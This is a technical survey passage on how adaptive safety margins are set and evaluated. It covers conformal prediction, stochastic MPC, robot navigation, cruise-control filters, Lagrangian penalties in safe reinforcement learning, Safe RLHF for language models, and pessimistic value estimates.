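A method can do well over a year but badly in one week. *Strongly adaptive* methods limit the regret (the extra loss compared with the best fixed margin) in every window of time, whatever its length. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SAOCP. It starts a new copy of an updating rule at every step and sets the copy's lifetime to a fixed multiple of the largest power of 2 that divides the step number. With a multiple of 8, the copy started at step 13 lasts 8 steps, the one started at step 12 lasts 32,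 and the one started at step 1,024 lasts 8,192. Some copies therefore always use only recent data. SAOCP weights the copies by how much they have improved on the combined result.

Each copy divides its step size by the square root of the sum of its past squared updates, (v − ε)², so it adjusts quickly at first and more slowly over time. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this rule SF-OGD and also test it alone.

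They prove that the regret in any window of k steps is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the largest possible error. DtACI can match this rate of growth for only one window length, chosen in advance. But the constant is so large that the bound is uninformative for short windows. With a 90% target, the loss on one step can never exceed 0.9D, so in a run of 10,000 steps the bound is higher than the largest possible total loss for any window shorter than about 2,800 steps. Evidence that the method works in short windows therefore has to come from experiments.

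For each of 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition, Bhatnagar and colleagues found the 20-step window in which each method's miss rate was furthest from the 10% target. With one of the three forecasting models, the gap in that window averaged 21 percentage points for SAOCP, 25 for SF-OGD and 31 for DtACI. Much of DtACI's disadvantage came from setting its margin as a percentile of past errors, and its gap fell to 24 points when it adjusted the margin directly. SAOCP also had the narrowest intervals, but its overall coverage was only 86.9%, which accounts for some of the difference in width.

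Susmann and colleagues got the opposite ranking in a simple simulation. They generated 50 series of 500 observations with perfect central forecasts, and raised the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through. All the methods came close to their targets of 80%, 90% and 95% without this change, but only AgACI and DtACI did with it. SAOCP and SF-OGD missed too often.

The likely cause is the choice of D, which sets the step size in SAOCP and SF-OGD. Susmann and colleagues estimated D from the first 50 observations, whose largest error would typically be about 0.5. After the change, a 90% interval had to extend 1.15 on either side. A system that sets its step size during a calm period can adapt too slowly to the first serious change, even if its theoretical guarantee covers every time window. On real influenza forecasts from 19 models, though, all four methods came within 10 percentage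 points of their targets, and SF-OGD did particularly well.

### Revising past errors

All these methods can also react slowly because their record of past errors is out of date. After a change, the forecasting model learns the new pattern, but the record still contains errors from before it learned. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recalculate the whole record at every step. For each past observation in a window of 250, they calculate the error the current model would make if it had trained on all the other observations in the window.

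Refitting the model 250 times per step would be slow, but some models allow a shortcut. The error with observation i left out equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − S_ii, where S_ii measures how strongly observation i influences its own prediction. If the model itself is also updated efficiently, the work per step grows with the square of the window length instead of its fourth power.

Jun and Ohn simulated 1,000 steps with a sudden change after step 250, using DtACI to set the target percentile and aiming for 90% coverage. With revision, coverage was 90.4% and the average interval width was 2.92. Without revision, the same model had 95.2% coverage and an average width of 4.16, because its large errors from just after the change kept the intervals wide long after it had adapted.

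Revision can therefore loosen a safety margin sooner, because it replaces the errors that had tightened it. That was justified in the simulation, where the new pattern stayed the same. If the pattern keeps changing, the original errors may be a better guide to the next change than the revised ones. The method also works only for models with the shortcut and only on forecast errors, since a collision remains a collision whatever a later model predicts.

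### Should caution rise faster than it falls?

The basic rule raises the safety margin more after a violation than it lowers it after a step without one, by a ratio of (1 − ε) to ε. For the delivery robot, which has a 1% target, that ratio is 99 to 1. The losses that DtACI uses have the same ratio, so a margin that is a centimetre too small counts 99 times as much as one that is a centimetre too large.

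A designer might still want the margin to fall more slowly. Suppose a violation adds a and a clean step removes b. This is just the basic rule with η = a + b and ε = b/(a + b), so as long as the margin stays within limits, the violation rate approaches

V/T = b / (a + b)

| Added by a violation | Removed by a clean step | Violation rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8 cm | 2 mm | 1% |
| 19.8 cm | 1 mm | 0.5% |
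| 39.6 cm | 2 mm | 0.5% |
| 19.8 cm | 19.8 cm | 50% |
| 19.8 cm | 0 | 0% |

Halving the speed of loosening roughly halves the target violation rate, whether or not the designer intended it. Loosening and tightening at equal speeds leads to violations on half of all steps.

To change the speed without changing the target, the system has to choose η before each step and use it for both tightening and loosening the margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average still approaches the target if η never becomes too small and increases only rarely. Their proof doesn't cover a robot that switches to a larger η after every violation, and that robot can miss its target. Suppose it uses η = 0.2 for a minute after each violation and η = 0.02 otherwise. The margin also loosens ten times as quickly during the fast minutes, so if those minutes contain one violation fewer than the 1% target allows,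 the slow periods end up with ten more than it allows, and the overall rate exceeds 1%. If violations come in clusters, the fast minutes contain more than the target allows, and the overall rate ends up below 1%.

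## How do controllers and robots adjust their margins?

Controllers usually apply a safety margin through *constraint tightening*. They plan against a stricter limit than the real one, and the gap between the two is the margin. For example, if a room has to stay above 21°C, the heating controller might plan for at least 21.5°C, so that a forecast error of up to half a degree still leaves the room warm enough. The delivery robot similarly plans for a distance of 1 metre, which is half a metre more than the distance that counts as a violation.

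Engineers can calculate the gap in advance from a chance constraint, but the result is often larger than necessary. *Adaptively Constrained Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Closed-Loop Constraint Satisfaction* (Oldewurtel, Sturzenegger and colleagues) describes a method that draws random samples of future disturbances and makes the gap large enough for the worst of them. If the delivery robot plans 10 steps ahead and chooses a speed and a direction for each, the paper's formula requires about 4,350 samples to meet a 1% limit with 99.9% confidence. A gap that covers all 4,350 will be too small for a new disturbance about once in 4,350 tries, although the operator would accept once in 100. The robot also spends much of its time far from people, which lowers the violation rate further.

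### Violation budgets in buildings

Around 2013, control engineers began to correct this excess caution with the system's own record. Oldewurtel and colleagues use the calculated gap only as a starting point. After each step, their controller multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on Y(t), the share of steps so far that were violations:

m(t+1) = m(t) × (1 + (Y(t) − ε)/γ)

The gap grows while the record is worse than the target and shrinks while the record is better. A larger γ slows these changes. Oldewurtel and colleagues suggest never letting the gap exceed its starting value, because the calculation already showed that value to be cautious enough.

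The basic rule reacts to the latest step and this one to the whole record, so they can move the gap in opposite directions. If the delivery robot has committed 20 violations in its first 1,000 steps, a 2% record, the gap keeps growing even if the next 1,000 steps pass without a violation. With γ = 10, it grows by about 47% over those steps. If the robot has instead committed 50 violations in 10,000 steps, it could commit another 50 in a row while the gap kept shrinking.

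The argument that the violation rate approaches its target also depends on strong assumptions. Oldewurtel and colleagues assume that the controller can cancel the last disturbance and reach any state in a single step, which lets it choose the probability of a violation freely. The best way to hit the target is then to violate the limit on purpose whenever the violation rate so far is below the target, which makes sense if violations save heating but not if they are collisions. They prove that this policy brings the rate closer to the target on average, except when it is already very close, and they argue without a full proof that the difference shrinks to zero.

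Comfort limits suit this kind of rule well. Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues point out in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation* (2013) that building specifications often state how far and for how long the temperature may leave a given range, in kelvin-hours per year. With an allowance of 50 kelvin-hours, a room could be one degree too cold for 50 hours or two degrees too cold for 25. The allowance therefore already limits the average violation over a long period. A thermometer also detects every violation immediately, and a warmer hour can make up for most of the harm done by a cold one.

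Korda and colleagues let a building carry unused allowance forward. If the building may average 0.01 kelvin-hours of discomfort per hour, it is allowed 10 kelvin-hours over its first 1,000 hours. If it has used only 4, the average would permit a room to be 6 degrees too cold for the next hour. They prevent this with a separate hard limit on the size of any single violation. They also let the controller gradually give old data less weight, which limits how much unused allowance can accumulate. If each hour's weight falls by 1% per hour, even a building with no violations can accumulate no more than 1 kelvin-hour of unused allowance.

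When the average violation is within its limit, their controller keeps the expected average for the next step within it too. If random disturbances push the average over the limit, it returns to within the limit with probability one. These guarantees require disturbances of limited size with a known distribution. Fabietti and Jones put a similar limit on average violations in systems that vary periodically, and tested their controller on a simulated building.

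### Learning how the gap affects violations

A count of violations shows whether the margin should grow or shrink, but not by how much. In *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023) argue that a method based on the average number of violations may converge slowly and assumes a degree of control that real systems often lack. They instead learn how the probability of meeting the limit depends on the margin.

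The controller uses one gap for a while and records at each step whether the system stayed within its limit. It then fits a smooth curve to the results from all the gaps tried so far, using a flexible statistical model called a Gaussian process. It uses the curve to pick the smallest gap that should keep the system within its limit often enough. It also occasionally tries a random gap so that the curve doesn't rest on a narrow range of values.

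Capone and colleagues tested this on a simulated power converter that had to meet its limit on 90% of steps. The gap settled after about 100 rounds, and in a run of 10,000 steps the converter met the limit 89.1% of the time. Its average running cost was lower than with three methods that calculate the gap from the distribution of the disturbances, although one of them did about as well when the disturbances were normally distributed.

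The experiments did not include a method that counts violations, so it isn't clear that this one is faster. Each round took 5,500 steps, so 100 rounds took 550,000. That is over six days for a robot that plans once a second and 63 years for a heating controller that plans once an hour. A power converter could finish them far sooner. The controller also has to try gaps that are too small before it can learn to avoid them, and Capone and colleagues recommend starting with cautious values where this matters. The gap stays fixed once learning ends, so the method doesn't respond to later changes.

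The controller in *Stochastic MPC with Realization-Adaptive Constraint Tightening* (Lee, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2022) adjusts its margin based on the disturbances that have already occurred, without waiting for violations. In the introductory example, a system receives two random pushes of −1, 0 or +1, and its final position must stay at or below 1 with a probability of at least two thirds. The controller therefore has to withstand six of the nine possible pairs of pushes, and Lee and colleagues choose the six that are easiest to withstand. If the first push is −1, away from the limit, the controller prepares for every possible second push. If the first push is +1, it prepares only for a second push of −1.

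The system is certain to stay within its limit after a lucky start but has only a one in three chance of doing so after an unlucky one. In three simulated examples, this approach reduced average control cost by up to 6% compared with an existing method. A robot near people, however, would save effort by giving up protection in the situations where people are hardest to protect.

### A robot among recorded pedestrians

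Lekeufack and colleagues' conformal controller adjusts a weight instead of a gap. Their robot's planner scores each route by how close it comes to the goal and how far it stays from pedestrians' predicted positions, and the weight sets how much distance from pedestrians counts. The weight rises when the nearest person is less than 2 metres away and falls when everyone is farther away. The controller's long-run guarantee depends on the assumption of eventual safety.

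Lekeufack and colleagues compared this with another adaptive planner. That planner uses adaptive conformal inference to draw a prediction set around each pedestrian's forecast position and treats the sets as obstacles. The table lists every run.

| Planner | Step size η | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, bold | – | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
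| Fixed, cautious | – | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | no |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | 4.0 m | no |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | no |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | 5.2 m | yes |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | 4.6 m | yes |
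| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | yes |

At its safe settings, the conformal controller took 30 to 40% less time than the planner with prediction sets. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute this to its ability to ignore forecast errors that don't matter. A wrong forecast for someone across the square enlarges the prediction sets, which may then block the robot's path, but it affects the conformal controller only if that person comes near the robot.

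The long-run guarantee doesn't explain why some runs were safe. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person, and every planner in the table met it, including the five that collided. The fixed bold planner averaged 4.1 metres, more than any version of the conformal controller. The controller avoided collisions when its weight rose quickly enough as someone approached, but the guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the weight rises.

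The pedestrians came from a video filmed without the robot, so they could not react to it. This probably makes some planners look worse than they are. When the prediction sets left no free route, the robot stopped, and the recorded pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Real people would usually step around a stationary robot. But they might also stop to look or hesitate in front of it, which would make the robot's forecasts worse than they were on the recording.

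A single scene can show that a method works in principle and that a setting can fail, but not how often collisions happen. Each row of the table is one run with the same start, goal and people. Even if the conformal controller's three safe runs had been independent, they would be consistent with a collision probability of up to 63% per run at 95% confidence.

In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) tried a similar controller on the same scene and another from the same video collection. Their robot uses a *control barrier function*, a constraint that limits how quickly the robot may approach somebody, depending on how close it already is. The conformal controller tightens this constraint when it was too loose given how people actually moved.

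In the shared scene, the robot with a fixed constraint was in collision for 13 video frames, or about 0.4 seconds. Adaptation reduced this to 2 to 6 frames and added at most 0.2 seconds to a 9-second trip. In the other scene, the fixed constraint led to 14 collision frames. The two strictest adaptive settings had none, but they took 19.2 seconds instead of 13.9. Results at the looser settings were uneven, with 4 collision frames at a middling target, none at a looser one and 18 at the loosest, which is further evidence that we can learn little about a setting from one run.

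Huriot and Sibai also gave the fixed constraint perfect forecasts, but the robot still collided for 13 frames in one scene and 11 in the other because it could not follow its planned speeds exactly. A margin that corrects only for forecast errors would not account for this error. The adaptive version avoided collisions in the second scene only because its strict targets added more distance than the forecast errors required.

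### Robots and traders that use up their allowance

In Lekeufack and colleagues' conveyor belt simulation, the controller held failed grasps to 5%. This simulation gives a much better measure of a failure rate, because each of its 1,000 runs had 2,000 steps. The robot also grasped as many items as it would have at the best constant speed that met the limit. Two standard learning methods, one designed to maximise successful grasps and the other to minimise failures, exceeded the limit, the second because it learned too slowly.

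The formulas behind the simulation also show how much the failure limit reduces successful grasps. The number of items per step is proportional to the square root of the belt's speed, and the share of failed grasps is proportional to the speed. At full speed, the robot would attempt about 10 items per step and fail on 20%, which leaves 8 successes. To keep failures at 5%, the belt has to run at a quarter of full speed, and the robot successfully grasps about 4.75 items per step. A controller that adjusts the belt's speed can find this speed without knowing the formulas, but it can't do better than a designer who knows them and sets the speed once.

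Their last experiment simulates a trader who buys or sells a share each hour according to a forecast of its return, over five years and 100 runs. The controller adjusts how confident a forecast must be before the trader acts on it, and it aims to keep losing trades to 25% of the investment per year. With a slightly useful forecast, the controller stayed within the limit and earned more than every alternative except one that traded on every forecast and exceeded the limit. With a forecast slightly worse than useless, the controller still let the trader continue until losses reached the limit.

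Rules that aim for a target violation rate loosen the margin until violations reach that rate, whether or not the extra risk brings any benefit. A heating controller saves energy each time it lets the room cool, but a robot on a quiet street might gain nothing by passing closer to people.

### A filter for cruise control

Cruise control allows a closer comparison, because researchers can repeat the same simulated drive with different margins. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added a safety filter to each of twelve finished controllers, most of them trained by machine learning. The filter changes acceleration and braking commands only as much as needed to keep the predicted distance to the car ahead above a limit. That limit is 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, or 25.5 metres at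 15 metres per second. A drive lasts up to 50 seconds and counts as safe only if the car never comes closer than the limit. Zhou and colleagues made the drives harder by adding weight to the car, putting it on a slope or weakening its response to commands, and by having the car ahead brake sharply.

The margin is extra distance added to this limit. The filter records a prediction error every tenth of a second, and once a second it sets the margin to the 90th percentile of the errors from the last 10 seconds. The margin cannot fall below about 9 centimetres, a minimum based on 500 earlier observations.

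To test adaptation fairly, Zhou and colleagues compared the adaptive filter with a fixed margin of 25 centimetres, which led to almost the same number of interventions. The adaptive filter made 622 of 720 drives safe and the fixed one 595, a difference of 3.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.3). The adaptive filter also switches between eight vehicle models, but in a separate test on 180 drives, the changing margin accounted for the whole gain in safety.

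In the paper's largest comparison, however, two filters that didn't learn from experience were safer:

| Filter | Safe drives out of 2,400 | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 0% |
| Fixed margin, 9 cm | 2,133 | 6.5% |
| Adaptive margin, at least 9 cm | 2,262 | 6.6% |
| Fixed margin, 45 cm | 2,287 | 6.8% |
| Robust filter | 2,375 | 8.0% |

The robust filter has no adjustable margin. It lets the distance above the limit shrink by at most a fifth per step, and it applies this rule under all eight vehicle models at once. It gave a slightly smoother ride than the adaptive filter but needed about 27% more computing time in a separate test. None of the filtered drives ended in a collision, while 904 of the unfiltered ones did, so the filters differed in following distance, not in crashes.

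The larger fixed margin did well because the worst prediction error was easy to anticipate. The filter's main model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. When that car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the predicted speed is off by 0.4 metres per second after a tenth of a second. In the filter's units, a margin of 45 centimetres is just enough to cover that error. The adaptive margin reacts late because the 90th percentile hardly moves until about a tenth of the recent errors are large. This takes about a second, and the braking lasts only 2 to 2.5 seconds. When Zhou and colleagues later added the other car's braking and acceleration to the model, the largest error fell from about 0.4 to 0.0035. Better predictions would therefore have helped more than any method of setting the margin.

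### When the robot's model of the world is wrong

Some robots plan with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A safety filter can use another network, trained on the world model's predictions, to estimate how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid. If the robot seems too close, the filter replaces the planned action with a cautious one. But if the world model is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

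In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) add a radius around the predicted state as a margin. At each step, their filter compares the last prediction with what the cameras recorded and updates the radius by adaptive conformal inference. It then searches for the least safe state within that radius and judges the planned action by that state. The filter starts with the largest permitted radius and reduces it only as predictions prove accurate.

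Two rival filters use signals from the models themselves. One, UNISafe, runs several prediction networks and becomes more cautious when their predictions differ. Cao and Bansal tested it with a simulated car that entered a slippery area and suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions were all wrong but still similar, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter, which responds to prediction error, steered away in time because the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up.

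In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other methods. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the world model or delayed its camera images, the new filter succeeded most often. UNISafe had fewer failures in that test, but mainly because it often stalled before finishing the task.

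They then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded throws, half of which had missed the bin, and each filter could interrupt them. When camera images were delayed by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best rival. The replays tested whether a filter intervened in time, but not whether the robot could then continue its task, the problem that made UNISafe stall in simulation.

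The mathematical guarantee is weak at the settings used on the real arm. With a probability of at least 75%, the fraction of steps on which prediction errors exceed the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that allows errors outside the radius on 56% of the steps. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's interventions can break this assumption. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments. None of the competing methods used a fixed radius, so the experiments show that a margin based on prediction errors is useful, but not that it has to adapt.

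### Where do adaptive margins beat fixed ones?

Only the tomato trials used a physical robot. Lekeufack and colleagues, like Huriot and Sibai, placed simulated robots among recordings of real people. The people walk realistically but can't react to the robot, and there were very few runs. The cruise control and conveyor belt studies were entirely simulated, with enough runs to measure differences of a few percentage points, but only under the conditions their designers thought to include.

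| Comparison | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lekeufack and colleagues, pedestrians | Collided or never arrived | Arrived safely at three of four step sizes |
| Huriot and Sibai, shared scene | 13 collision frames | 2 to 6 collision frames |
| Lekeufack and colleagues, conveyor belt | As many grasps, if the designer knows the right speed | As many grasps, without that knowledge |
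| Zhou and colleagues, same number of interventions | 595 of 720 safe | 622 of 720 safe |
| Zhou and colleagues, fixed margin chosen on similar drives | 162 of 180 safe | 158 of 180 safe |

The pedestrian studies show the largest advantages for adaptation, but they compare it with weak alternatives. Lekeufack and colleagues tested only two fixed settings, one at each extreme, and a setting between them might also have allowed a safe crossing of the square. Zhou and colleagues instead tried eight fixed margins on one set of drives and tested the best one on another set, where it was safe on 4 more drives than the adaptive margin. With only 180 drives, that difference could easily be due to chance.

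Adaptation therefore helps most when the designer can't test fixed margins under realistic conditions beforehand. If such tests are possible, a well-chosen fixed margin can be just as safe, and it is already in place before anything unexpected happens.

All of these systems also had plenty of data to adapt to. The robots and the cruise control filter measured a distance or a prediction error at every step, and the conveyor belt and the heating controllers had targets that allowed frequent violations. No experiment here tested a margin that depended only on counts of serious but very rare events.

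## How do learning agents adjust penalties and pessimism?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. To discourage harmful shortcuts, designers can add a second score, the *cost*, which counts harmful events, and limit its average per run. The agent must then earn as much reward as it can within that limit. A common training method subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and adjusts the size of the penalty during training.

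The penalty acts as a safety margin measured in reward instead of metres. If the delivery robot earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 2 points each time it comes too close to a person, it learns to come that close only where doing so saves more than 2 metres. A larger penalty makes it more cautious.

### The penalty update

After each round of training, the system measures the average cost c, compares it with the limit d and changes the price p:

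p(t+1) = max(0, p(t) + η(c(t) − d))

This is the basic rule for the margin, with the cost in place of v and the limit in place of ε. The only addition is the floor at zero, because a negative p could reward the robot for violations. Mathematicians call p a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose the delivery robot trains in simulation on trips of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 10 violations per trip and η = 0.02. At a penalty of 2, further training leaves the number of violations unchanged. Each point above 2 removes 10 violations per trip before the next update, and each point below adds 10. The robot starts with a penalty of 2 and 30 violations per trip.

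| Update | Violations per trip | Compared with the limit | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +20 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 26 | +16 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 18.8 | +8.8 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 9.8 | −0.2 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −9.1 | 2.71 |

A new distance takes effect on the robot's next step, but a new price has no effect until the robot has learned from it.

### Why the penalty oscillates

In the example, the penalty peaks just as violations fall to the limit, so it keeps pushing them down. Violations drop to zero by the sixth update and stay there for four updates while the penalty slowly falls. By the time violations approach 10 again, the penalty is down to 1.55, which is too low to stop them from rising. They reach 20 per trip at update 16, and the cycle repeats.

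In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw the same pattern in real training runs, where the penalty lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the violations. The penalty accumulates past violations, and the agent's behaviour accumulates the effects of past penalties, so each responds late to the other. Proofs that the method eventually works have relied on the penalty changing more slowly than the behaviour. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the penalty changes this slowly, the agent may commit many violations before it takes full effect.

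Their remedy is PID control, which the conformal methods described earlier also borrow. The price becomes

p = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

Using only the accumulated excess gives the original rule. The proportional term, K_P, raises the penalty per violation immediately when there are too many violations and removes the increase as violations fall. If the delivery robot's penalty per violation includes an extra 0.05 points for each excess violation, violations fall from 30 per trip to 16, 7.8 and 4.1, then rise slowly and never exceed 10.5 again. The derivative term, K_D, responds only when violations are rising, so it can raise the penalty before they reach the limit.

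Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The original rule overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. A larger step size reduced the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes while keeping rewards high. In a task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

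However, *Sauté RL* (2022), which presents a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID and the original rule, even after considerable tuning. In one driving task, the average cost during training was lower with PID (13.7, versus 16.7 without it), but the highest-cost 1% of runs had costs of at least 83 with PID, compared with at least 64 without it.

Unlike a distance, a penalty also has an effect that depends on the size of the rewards. If the robot earned 10 points per metre instead of 1, a penalty of 2 would deter almost nothing. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the penalty based on how strongly rewards and costs each changed the agent's behaviour. Learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

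Researchers are still trying to make the penalty weight respond sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that continuously estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the penalty weight, and corrects for it. The method also starts with a limit near the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real one, which steadies training but allows violations at the start. The largest reported reduction in violations is 74%.

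*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts the penalty before the average cost exceeds the limit. It calculates a second average cost that gives more weight to high-reward runs, and applies the penalty whenever the two averages add up to more than the limit. With a limit of 10, for example, an ordinary average of 6 and a weighted average of 7 trigger the penalty. If the two averages are similar, the penalty starts at about half the limit. This extra caution can reduce reward. Yu and colleagues prove that the method finds the best permitted behaviour only if one of its settings matches the ideal penalty, which designers don't know in advance.

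A single penalty weight also applies equally in every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a network to set a separate weight for each situation, so a crowded pavement could have a higher weight than an empty one. This makes oscillation worse, partly because the network may penalise safe situations too heavily when they resemble dangerous ones. The paper therefore trains the network towards calculated target weights.

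### Totals in which safe steps cancel violations

*Online optimisation with long-term constraints* is the general theory behind these penalties. In each round, a learner chooses an action, then observes the action's loss and how far it was above or below a limit. The learner may exceed the limit in some rounds, but its total excess must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess shrinks to zero. The learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed action that respects the limit, must also grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

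As with the margin and the violation rate, the total excess is at most the rise in the penalty weight divided by η, so it stays bounded if the penalty weight does.

But this total subtracts the unused allowance from safe rounds. A total that counts only the excesses can look very different, as two trips with a limit of 10 violations each show:

| | Violations | Difference from the limit | Excess only |
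|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Second trip | 20 | +10 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Judged by the first total, compliance appears perfect, although the second trip had twice as many violations as allowed. The same thing happens in the oscillating example, where the total after 12 updates is 22 violations below the allowance, but the excesses alone add up to 45. Stooke and colleagues counted only excesses when they compared training runs, so periods with few violations could not cancel them out.

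### A penalty on harmful answers

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), paid raters judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and two additional models learned to predict their judgments. The first gave each answer a reward for helpfulness, and the second gave it a cost, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

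During training, the price on harmfulness rose when the average cost was above a threshold and fell when it was below. Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of the price, which kept it positive:

ln p(t+1) = ln p(t) + η × p(t) × (average cost − threshold)

With η = 0.04, a price of 1 and an average cost 2 points above the threshold, the price rises by about 8%.

Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers on test questions from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by the raters. The changing penalty weight can't explain all of this reduction, because each round also brought new ratings and the later rounds added questions designed to provoke harmful answers. A more direct comparison used seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights did less well than the changing one. The rule for adjusting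 the weight also depended on the model that scored harmfulness, which classified about 85% of answers correctly in the second and third rounds.

Because the limit applied to the average cost, harmless answers could cancel harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a harmless answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful one with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful. Under the basic rule, many clean steps are needed to offset one violation, but here one very harmless answer can offset two harmful ones.

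Peng and colleagues replaced every negative cost with zero when updating the penalty, an approach inspired by earlier work on online optimisation with hard constraints. The penalty can therefore rise but never fall, like a margin with a target rate of zero, so they capped it. When an answer was already harmless, they trained the model only for helpfulness.

| Share of answers judged harmful | Safe RLHF | Peng and colleagues |
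|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, cost model | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, cost model | 23.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 | 54.1% | 31.4% |

The two judges assessed partly different questions, so only the numbers within a row are comparable. The Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, even though it gave harmful answers. The new method had a higher average helpfulness score on both models. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the separate treatment of harmless answers.

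*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the same update for models that also process images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about the finished model, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes its alternative as a limit that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

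*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps an adjustable penalty but aims to ensure that the final model from training approaches the right solution. This matters because developers usually release only one version of a model, while an average over training covers many. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model generates answers.

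### Pessimism about uncertain payoffs

An agent can also be cautious about how much reward it expects. Many agents estimate the future reward from each action and prefer the action with the highest estimate. This favours actions whose reward they have overestimated. A common correction is to train two networks and use the lower of their estimates.

Suppose two networks estimate that a shortcut will earn the delivery robot 10 and 14 points, and the main road 11 and 11.5. The shortcut has the higher average, 12 against 11.25, but a pessimistic robot compares the lower estimates, 10 and 11, and takes the main road. More generally, an agent can subtract a multiple of the networks' disagreement from their average, and that multiple acts as its safety margin.

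Too much pessimism stops an agent from trying actions that might turn out well. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) found in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the best degree of pessimism varies between tasks and during training. Their method, TOP, chooses before each run whether to subtract the full disagreement or nothing. It becomes more likely to choose that setting again if the run earns more reward than the previous one, and less likely if the run earns less.

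In simulated running and hopping tasks, TOP performed as well as the better of the two fixed settings. The better setting was optimistic for a running robot called HalfCheetah and pessimistic for a hopping robot. Adding TOP's adjustment of pessimism to a standard pessimistic agent, without TOP's other changes, raised HalfCheetah's average reward from 9,566 to 12,477. The hopping robot's average reward rose only from 3,390 to 3,458.

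*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises TOP for learning only once per run. In two tasks where moderate pessimism would have helped, TOP failed to find it, because an immediate rise in reward was a poor sign of how well the agent was learning overall. The paper's alternative estimates how far off the value predictions are and adjusts the pessimism after every training step.

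*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded rewards to limit a driving agent's pessimism. Training lowers the agent's reward estimates for actions it is considering, but this effect fades once an estimate falls below the reward received in the recorded drives.

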